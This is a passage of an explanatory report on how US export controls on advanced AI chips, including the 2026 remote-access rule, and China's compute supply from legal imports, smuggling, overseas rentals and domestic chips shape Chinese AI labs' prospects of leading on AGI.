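# How export controls and compute scarcity shape Chinese expectations of reaching AGI first

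## What the US controls restrict and what being first would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before selling the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. The controls affect the competition between American and Chinese companies to build more capable AI models. Several of these companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do. Chinese developers often name computing power as their main handicap, and several expect the United States to stay ahead. How much this handicap explains that expectation depends on what the controls cover, what they still allowed at each stage, and what a speaker means by "first".

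"Superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that US government documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, following an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026. A "super intelligence chip" in a regulation is therefore an ordinary AI chip.

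### Compute and chips

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run AI models. A model consists largely of numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Pretraining builds the basic capabilities and takes a great deal of compute; post-training then refines how the model does particular tasks, according to a report on Chinese labs by VOA, the US-funded international broadcaster.

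Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. A lab has to divide its chips between research compute, for experiments and training, and serving compute, for answering users. A successful model makes this division harder because it attracts more users. After the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy Nvidia chips to run them, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary critical of the controls.

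Governments have little control over most of what goes into an AI model. Methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and the United States can't use electricity to hold China back, since China generates more than twice as much. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A shipment has a seller, a buyer and a border to cross, and US law can apply even to chips made in foreign factories because they contain American technology. When a company rents computing power, the chip stays where it is and only data moves, which is why renting escaped the controls for four years.

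### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to export chips above set performance limits to China, which BIS confirmed included Hong Kong and Macau. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, as well as components that Chinese firms might use to build such equipment themselves.

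Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, to fall just below the US limits, and sold them legally for about a year. In October 2023, BIS changed the limits to cover both chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. BIS stated in a later notice that the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company now needed the same licence as its parent.

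Since that revision, BIS has measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable.

Nvidia responded with another compliant chip, the H20. According to Brookings, it sold hundreds of thousands of them in China and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from them in 2024. BIS next tightened the rules in December 2024, targeting manufacturing but leaving the H20 on sale. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking tools. It did so through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority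 over goods that companies make abroad with American technology. It also added a control on the high-bandwidth memory that keeps an AI chip's processors supplied with data.

Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced design was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. This made it harder for a Chinese designer to order such chips abroad through a middleman.

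The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, was far more ambitious. Formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it set out to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide, likened it to Allied rationing in the First World War. Close allies kept almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes got none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps measured in TPP. The rule would have made it much harder for Chinese companies to use third countries to obtain chips they could not import.

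Brookings cites an objection from the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who thought the rule's drafters seemed to expect transformative AI within three to five years. Over a longer period, he argued, the countries under caps would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the restriction would strengthen the industry it was meant to hold back. Whether a given control helps or hurts the American position therefore depends partly on when one thinks AGI will come.

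In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that older controls on China stayed in place and that BIS issued new warnings. BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, "risks violating" US rules. It would also treat supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. Such a warning is much weaker than a general licence requirement, and ordinary commercial renting of computing power continued.

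### Two permitted chips and a reluctant buyer

The H20 lost its exemption in April 2025, when the Commerce Department declared that the chip no longer complied. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Trump defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete". By then the Chinese government had changed its position too, and officials told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia stopped making it.

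The same thing happened with a much stronger chip, the H200, which sits below Nvidia's top Blackwell line. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China. On 13 January BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips, defined as those with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, to case-by-case review. The conditions included checks on customers, a 50% cap on volume and laboratory testing in the United States. Because the chips had to enter the country for testing, they would presumably also incur a 25% import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

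American regulators approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies. As of mid-May 2026, Nvidia had sold none under those approvals because the Chinese authorities would not let the companies buy them. By July, reports described shipments as minimal.

Brookings offers several reasons for the block. Chinese officials may be putting the domestic chip industry ahead of AI developers' needs, much as they once protected China UnionPay by keeping Visa and Mastercard out of the home market while it grew into a serious competitor. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there only in 2024, twelve years after China lost a World Trade Organization case on the matter. Officials had also learned from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw a chip once Chinese firms depended on it. Brookings adds that Chinese developers can work around the shortage with better software and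 domestic hardware, and that officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the top model. On this reading, Beijing regards the American lead as temporary and expects plentiful Chinese chips to erase it.

These are an American commentator's inferences from Chinese conduct. The bank-card precedent and the H20 reversal are matters of record and make the first two reasons plausible. The claim that Chinese companies do not need American chips is weaker, since Brookings grants that they would be delighted to have more. Either way, Chinese labs are now short of compute both because Washington withholds the best chips by law and because Beijing has turned down the next best as a matter of industrial policy.

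### Closing the route through other countries

For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters could question whether the old requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes a year in which the chips could reach these companies, with no clear count of how many did.

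BIS closed the route through Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, clarified that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using what they already had.

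These controls did not cover renting computing power. BIS held in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling cloud computing was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

A scandal over one of Nvidia's customers brought the gap into public view. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese firms with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case.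 Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before the new rule came out. The scandal hardly explains the rule by itself, since the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access.

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The figure is easier to grasp in chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

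1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Fewer chips reach the limit if they are newer and faster. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

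The restrictions cover the obvious workarounds. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the rule. Access through an intermediary also counts, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator cannot or will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. An operator also needs permission to turn over chips already in place to restricted customers, according to The National Law Review (2026). But compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks videos or products for users, does not need a licence if the supplier reports it to BIS.

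The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt, subject to monthly reporting. Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The remainder of the Diffusion Rule has been formally rescinded.

The rule imposes a licence requirement, not a ban, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule's practical effect depends on how many licences it grants. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had pressed Congress for the remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate rentals, and the bill has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that existing statute clearly supports every part of the rule.

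Operators who were already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, a period that ends on 17 February 2027 according to BIS guidance of 1 December. Until then much of the rented compute may keep running, so Chinese releases from the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence of what labs can do without it.

### Four meanings of "first"

Reaching AGI first would be a single event, and it is the one that matters to people who think AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. It is also the hardest to forecast, because people define AGI differently and could disagree about whether the same system had ended the race.

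Having the best model at a given date is a smaller achievement than reaching AGI first, and it is easier to measure because testers can compare models on the same tasks. The lead can change with each release. Brookings is describing this kind of lead when it puts Chinese models "several months behind the cutting edge". A country could have the best model for years and still not reach AGI first if a rival found the decisive method.

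Individual companies build models, so a company's position can differ from its country's. A Chinese lab might overtake all but one of its American competitors while China as a whole stayed behind. It might also lead in customers or revenue without having the best model. A founder who talks about catching up may mean catching up with one American company, in which case the remark is little evidence about either country's position.

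Brookings thinks the Chinese government is aiming for the widest use of AI. The state's AI Plus programme promotes AI in science, industry and consumption, and a good, cheap model is enough for much of that work. Brookings cites some estimates that Chinese AI prices are on average a sixth of American ones. Being first in use depends more on low prices, electricity and computing power to run models for users than on the largest training run, so controls that hold back a flagship model could leave this ambition largely intact.

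Most of the well-known forecasts by Chinese lab leaders and analysts are about which model will be best at some date or how companies will rank. A prediction that Chinese models will trail by six months in 2028 is a prediction about AGI only if we also assume that AGI will come from the same line of development and will arrive while the gap is still open.

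## Where Chinese labs get their computing power and how much they have

Chinese companies get AI compute by buying foreign chips legally, renting chips in other countries, buying smuggled chips, and using chips that Chinese firms design. Nobody publishes a reliable total. Nvidia and AMD report enough about their sales for outsiders to estimate the legal purchases fairly closely, but cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the only evidence of smuggling comes from court cases and press investigations. Most estimates of the total come from think-tanks and newsletters, several of which want tighter export controls.

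These analysts mostly count in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit can be misleading because it ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed to satisfy export controls. But the H20 reads its memory very quickly, which arguably makes it better than an H100 for running models that are answering users.

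### The size of each channel

The most detailed count by channel is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter published in April 2026:

| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
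| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion piece, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backwards from the computing that China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both estimates are rough, so they could agree by chance, and ChinaTalk claimed only to have the right order of magnitude.

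Later counts are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, counted 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026, including Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported these figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* in October, before the new rule on rented compute. About 1 million of the total was rented. Hindustan Times, also citing IFP, puts remote access at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth, which would be about 900,000. That leaves roughly 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese chips together.

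Part of the increase since April is real growth, and part comes from different methods. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk in November 2026, uses a new model to estimate the rented share at about a fifth, whereas ChinaTalk's April count put it above a third. The shares are less reliable than the amounts because each share depends on how much the analyst counted in the other channels.

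**Legal purchases and stockpiles.** Most of the 460,000 consists of chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits then in force. Besides the H20s, Chinese buyers obtained about 116,000 H800s, each of which matches an H100 in arithmetic performance, and 121,000 of the weaker A800s. Before the first controls, they had also bought perhaps 198,000 A100s, released in 2020. Some of this hardware must have worn out by now, but ChinaTalk does not subtract it.

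With the H20 gone and Beijing blocking the H200, Chinese firms turned to Nvidia graphics cards that perform just below the export limits and are usually sold to gamers and designers. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, they bought more than a million of these cards in 2026 to use for AI. Hindustan Times also mentions reports of a large number of H200s, which are better chips, in Hong Kong. Beijing could let them into the mainland if the shortage became severe enough.

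Rented compute is more useful to a lab than its share of the total suggests, because the chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. Training a big model requires thousands of chips to work on one calculation and exchange results constantly, so 10,000 chips scattered among fifty owners cannot replace 10,000 in one building. In ChinaTalk's count, rented clusters make up a fifth of all compute but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was using at the end of 2025.

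The delay in sending data between countries doesn't seem to prevent Chinese labs from doing large-scale training on chips abroad, although ChinaTalk cited it in its April count as a reason to doubt that they could do much. Delay matters when a user is waiting for an answer, but a lab can deliver its training data once, before the run begins. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

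Other evidence suggests that Chinese labs train their best models on foreign chips. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could only have rented or smuggled such chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin concludes from his conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that frontier training still depends largely on Blackwell-class hardware that the labs access through offshore partners.

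The research group Epoch AI tracks known overseas sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. ChinaTalk estimates that 94% of the rented compute at those sites is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. But ChinaTalk's totals for rented compute rose only from 1.03 million in April to 1.2 million in November, so the April figure was probably too high for its date.

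US officials can easily find capacity this concentrated. Tencent had reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle dropped the deal shortly before the rule came out, after US officials voiced concern, according to ChinaTalk. Smaller rentals through ordinary cloud accounts are much harder to detect. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than 60%.

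**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000, and adjusting them for overstatement and undetected cases gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle gave about 700,000.

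The range is wide mainly because of Epoch's guess that authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips. The implied total is eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. A single case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of chips. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), gave a median estimate of about 140,000 diverted chips for 2024.

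Epoch says its figure of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's compute, while IFP puts the share at a fifth. The two shares conflict less than they appear to, because IFP included rented chips in the total and Epoch did not.

Trade statistics support the view that large quantities of chips are smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling may have slowed since Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. China has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, some of it Blackwell, but industry insiders in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia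 Chips* say these fall far short of what training requires.

**Chinese chips.** Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers. The rest comes from about a dozen firms, including Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, and Cambricon. Of the about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, 2.2 million came from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

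Some chips designed by Chinese companies are made in foreign factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC in violation of the controls. Huawei's 910B uses one die and its 910C uses two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million. TSMC's dies could in principle have covered all of them, so Huawei's past shipments are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can produce. Other Chinese designers also depend on foreign factories. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, says that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to ByteDance and Baidu since the November rule ended a self-certification route for such orders.

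### How far behind the American total

Published comparisons put American compute at anywhere from five to about fifty times China's because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the total performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China, a ratio of five to one. ChinaTalk compares its figure of 2.8 million for China with Epoch's estimate of 20 million for the chips that leading designers had produced worldwide. If American companies had all the rest, the ratio would be about six to one.

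ServerNews says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's compute for training AI. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for AI computing power, but the training figure is more plausible. By IFP's own count, China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so a 16-fold advantage in total compute would give the United States about 74 million, more than three times Epoch's worldwide figure from the spring. American labs can put far more chips into experiments and training runs, while Chinese companies have to serve many users from a smaller stock.

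The widest gap is in production. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The Institute for Progress estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling. The range depends on whether one counts Blackwell chips at their 8-bit speed or their faster 4-bit speed. The gap in the compute each country can use is much smaller because so much of what China uses is American.

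The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) cites an official Chinese research centre's figure of 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power in China at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the centre was counting 16-bit operations, the total equals about 2.6 million H100s, close to the 2.7 million that IFP's figures leave for legal imports and Chinese chips. If it was counting 8-bit operations, the total equals half as many H100s. The article also reports that China has 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

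*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections of capital expenditure in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle are projected to spend $764 billion, about seven and a half times the $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Heffernan is a secondary source, but the American figure is in line with CNAS (2026), which in May put the same five companies' plans at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. Chinese spending is growing slightly faster in percentage terms, but from a base so much smaller that the gap in dollars still widens every year.

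A Chinese company may also get less compute for its money, because smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. Some Chinese buyers can afford more chips but have no permitted way to buy them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned every application without acting. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China rents.

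### Who goes short

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are best placed to withstand a shortage. They reportedly hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and Chinese chipmakers serve them first. They can also pay for compute with revenue from shopping, games and advertising. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned investors that its compute deficit could worsen over the next two years.

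DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax have no such businesses behind them. Hindustan Times reports that none of these labs is profitable and that each has to keep releasing new models to raise the money it runs on. A lab that misses a release because it lacks chips therefore finds it harder to pay for more. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar says that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk". According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution named capital alongside compute as a constraint on the Chinese industry.

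A lab's finances do not fully predict how badly the November rule will hurt it. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Alibaba has money but is exposed to the rule, and it is moving the training of its Qwen models onto T-Head's chips. DeepSeek has little income but has prepared for the change, and according to Graylin it is now partly state-owned, with a valuation based on expected government support. Moonshot appears worst placed because it is short of money and depends on rented computing power.

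ByteDance may depend even more on rented computing power than Triolo's remark suggests. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. ByteDance may be able to keep some of that capacity, because the new rule exempts compute used only to rank videos for users. But bankers are already reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that would supply computing power to ByteDance.

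The shortage barely affects companies that build products on other firms' models. Jia Zijian, who founded an education-technology firm, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few of these companies train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most powerful chips. The shortage mainly affects the dozen or so developers trying to stay near the frontier.

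### Why Chinese factories cannot fill the gap

CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview by a European institute for Asian studies, singles out two bottlenecks, memory production and the equipment that prints circuits.

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has to use older machines with longer wavelengths and expose each fine layer several times. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment, so SMIC makes fewer chips with the same equipment and a smaller share of them work.

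The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC was mass-producing in 2018. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable domestic extreme ultraviolet lithography machine was about five years away.

Sources disagree about how tightly SMIC limits Huawei. While Huawei was still using up its TSMC dies, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. In December 2026 Hindustan Times still described SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow. Epoch considers memory the main obstacle, according to figures relayed by ServerNews, and the evidence from China's leading memory maker supports Epoch's view.

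AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. A single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack had an 82% chance of being good, only about one stack in five would work:

0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20

The 82% is an illustration, but the result matches a Hindustan Times report that only a fifth of the output is usable at CXMT, the Chinese company trying to make HBM3 memory. South Korean suppliers began shipping that generation in 2022. Since December 2024, US rules have also blocked China from buying such memory abroad. As a result, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 contain Chinese memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. More processors from SMIC would not help much without the memory to go with them.

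Chinese-made chips are less useful because most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to another chip takes months of skilled work. Each Chinese chipmaker also has its own software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, calls these systems relatively closed and says moving models between them is costly, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

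More hopefully, the same article in Global Times, a state newspaper, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B running on their hardware the day it was released in November. But that model is small, and running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training a large one on it. Graylin counts the engineers' time, as well as the missing computing power, among the burdens of the controls.

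### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it showed at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips so that software can treat them as one computer. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimated that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, a full SuperPoD has the arithmetic speed of roughly 1,000 to 1,600 leading Nvidia chips.

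During training, each chip processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. All the chips must then combine their results before the next step can begin, so slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from July 2025, found that Nvidia's links were more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the Ascend 910C. The network in CloudMatrix 384, an earlier Huawei cluster, had narrowed that gap but still carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's. Huawei's long experience with telecommunications equipment makes it well equipped to work on this part of the problem.

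Graylin calls the approach expensive but viable for training, and considerably less effective at lowering the cost of answering users. Suppose one strong chip can produce 1,000 answers a minute and a weak one 200. Five weak chips match the strong one, but their owner has to buy, power and cool all five, and linking them adds the cost of a network without making any of them more efficient. A company pays this extra cost once to train a model but again for every answer the model gives, so the total grows with the number of users.

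Analysts at Morgan Stanley are more positive about serving. They say Chinese chipmakers are winning orders because their chips generate text at competitive prices, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). Both views can be right. A cheap, modest chip may suit a company with a small model to run, and a Chinese buyer is comparing it with Nvidia chips that it can't legally import or can get only at a smuggler's markup. Chinese companies are still at a disadvantage against American companies, which serve their users on better hardware.

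### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

| Forecaster | Forecast | Starting point or assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFP, in ServerNews | 8.8 million H100-equivalents available to China in 2027, about 65% of them American-designed | Rented compute grows from 1 million to 2.8 million |
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese chips take nearly 90% of sales in China in 2026 | Beijing keeps promoting domestic chips and factories expand |
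| UBS, in Hindustan Times | Chinese makers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028 | Up from 40% in 2025 |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Business Times | 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips at the end of the decade | Up from 42% in 2025; a state data-centre plan takes at least 80% of its technology from local suppliers |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei produces 2% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2027, down from 5% in 2025 | Huawei makes 4 million chips, a very aggressive assumption |

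The banks and TrendForce forecast market share, which can rise without much growth in computing power. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026 and their share to rise from 45% to nearly 90%. If both figures are right, total sales will stay roughly flat or fall slightly, because Chinese chips are mostly replacing Nvidia's. Each Chinese chip is also less powerful than the Nvidia chip it replaces, so China could come close to self-sufficiency in market share while adding less computing power than it did the year before.

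IFP's 65% covers everything Chinese companies can use, including chips from earlier years, smuggled chips and rented ones, so it does not necessarily conflict with a Chinese share of 90%. IFP's forecast for 2027 assumed that renting would almost triple, but the United States restricted renting a month after the forecast. If Chinese companies lost all rented capacity and nothing else changed, they would have about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027, up from 3.6 million in 2026 excluding rented chips. China's compute would still grow, but much more slowly than IFP expected.

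The Council on Foreign Relations makes generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei will produce. Even if Huawei doubled its output in 2027, it would fall further behind Nvidia, which is selling more chips and making each new generation faster. The Council supports the controls, as the title of its analysis shows, but its conclusion does not depend on pessimism about SMIC. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is close to the Council's 4%. It expects the chips Huawei makes that year to have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia supplies worldwide.

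Huawei's plans suggest that its chips will improve steadily. It says the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and it has announced further chips for 2028 and 2029. All of them still trail Nvidia's best chips on published specifications. Feith expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to widen to as much as 17 times by 2027, while Graylin cites congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, when the H200 will be about four years old.

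These forecasts leave open whether a Chinese lab can train a frontier model without American chips, which depends on how reliable Chinese chips are as well as how many there are. A long training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and frequent faults can make a large cluster much less useful than its specifications suggest. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs at close to Western performance. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter.

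## How a shortage of compute becomes a lag in capability

A lab that is short of chips loses time at almost every stage of its work. Researchers usually try an idea on small models before they put it into a large one, and most ideas fail. With fewer chips, they test fewer ideas each month, or test them on models too small to show whether they still work at full size. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance, says the shortage also makes it harder for Chinese labs to attract researchers from the United States, who would have less freedom to experiment.

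Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in 2026 that exploratory research takes ideas and very few chips, according to a translated transcript in The Low Down, a newsletter by Momentum Works. The transcript is from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. His claim is more plausible for finding an idea than for testing it, since a lab still has to try a promising idea on a large model.

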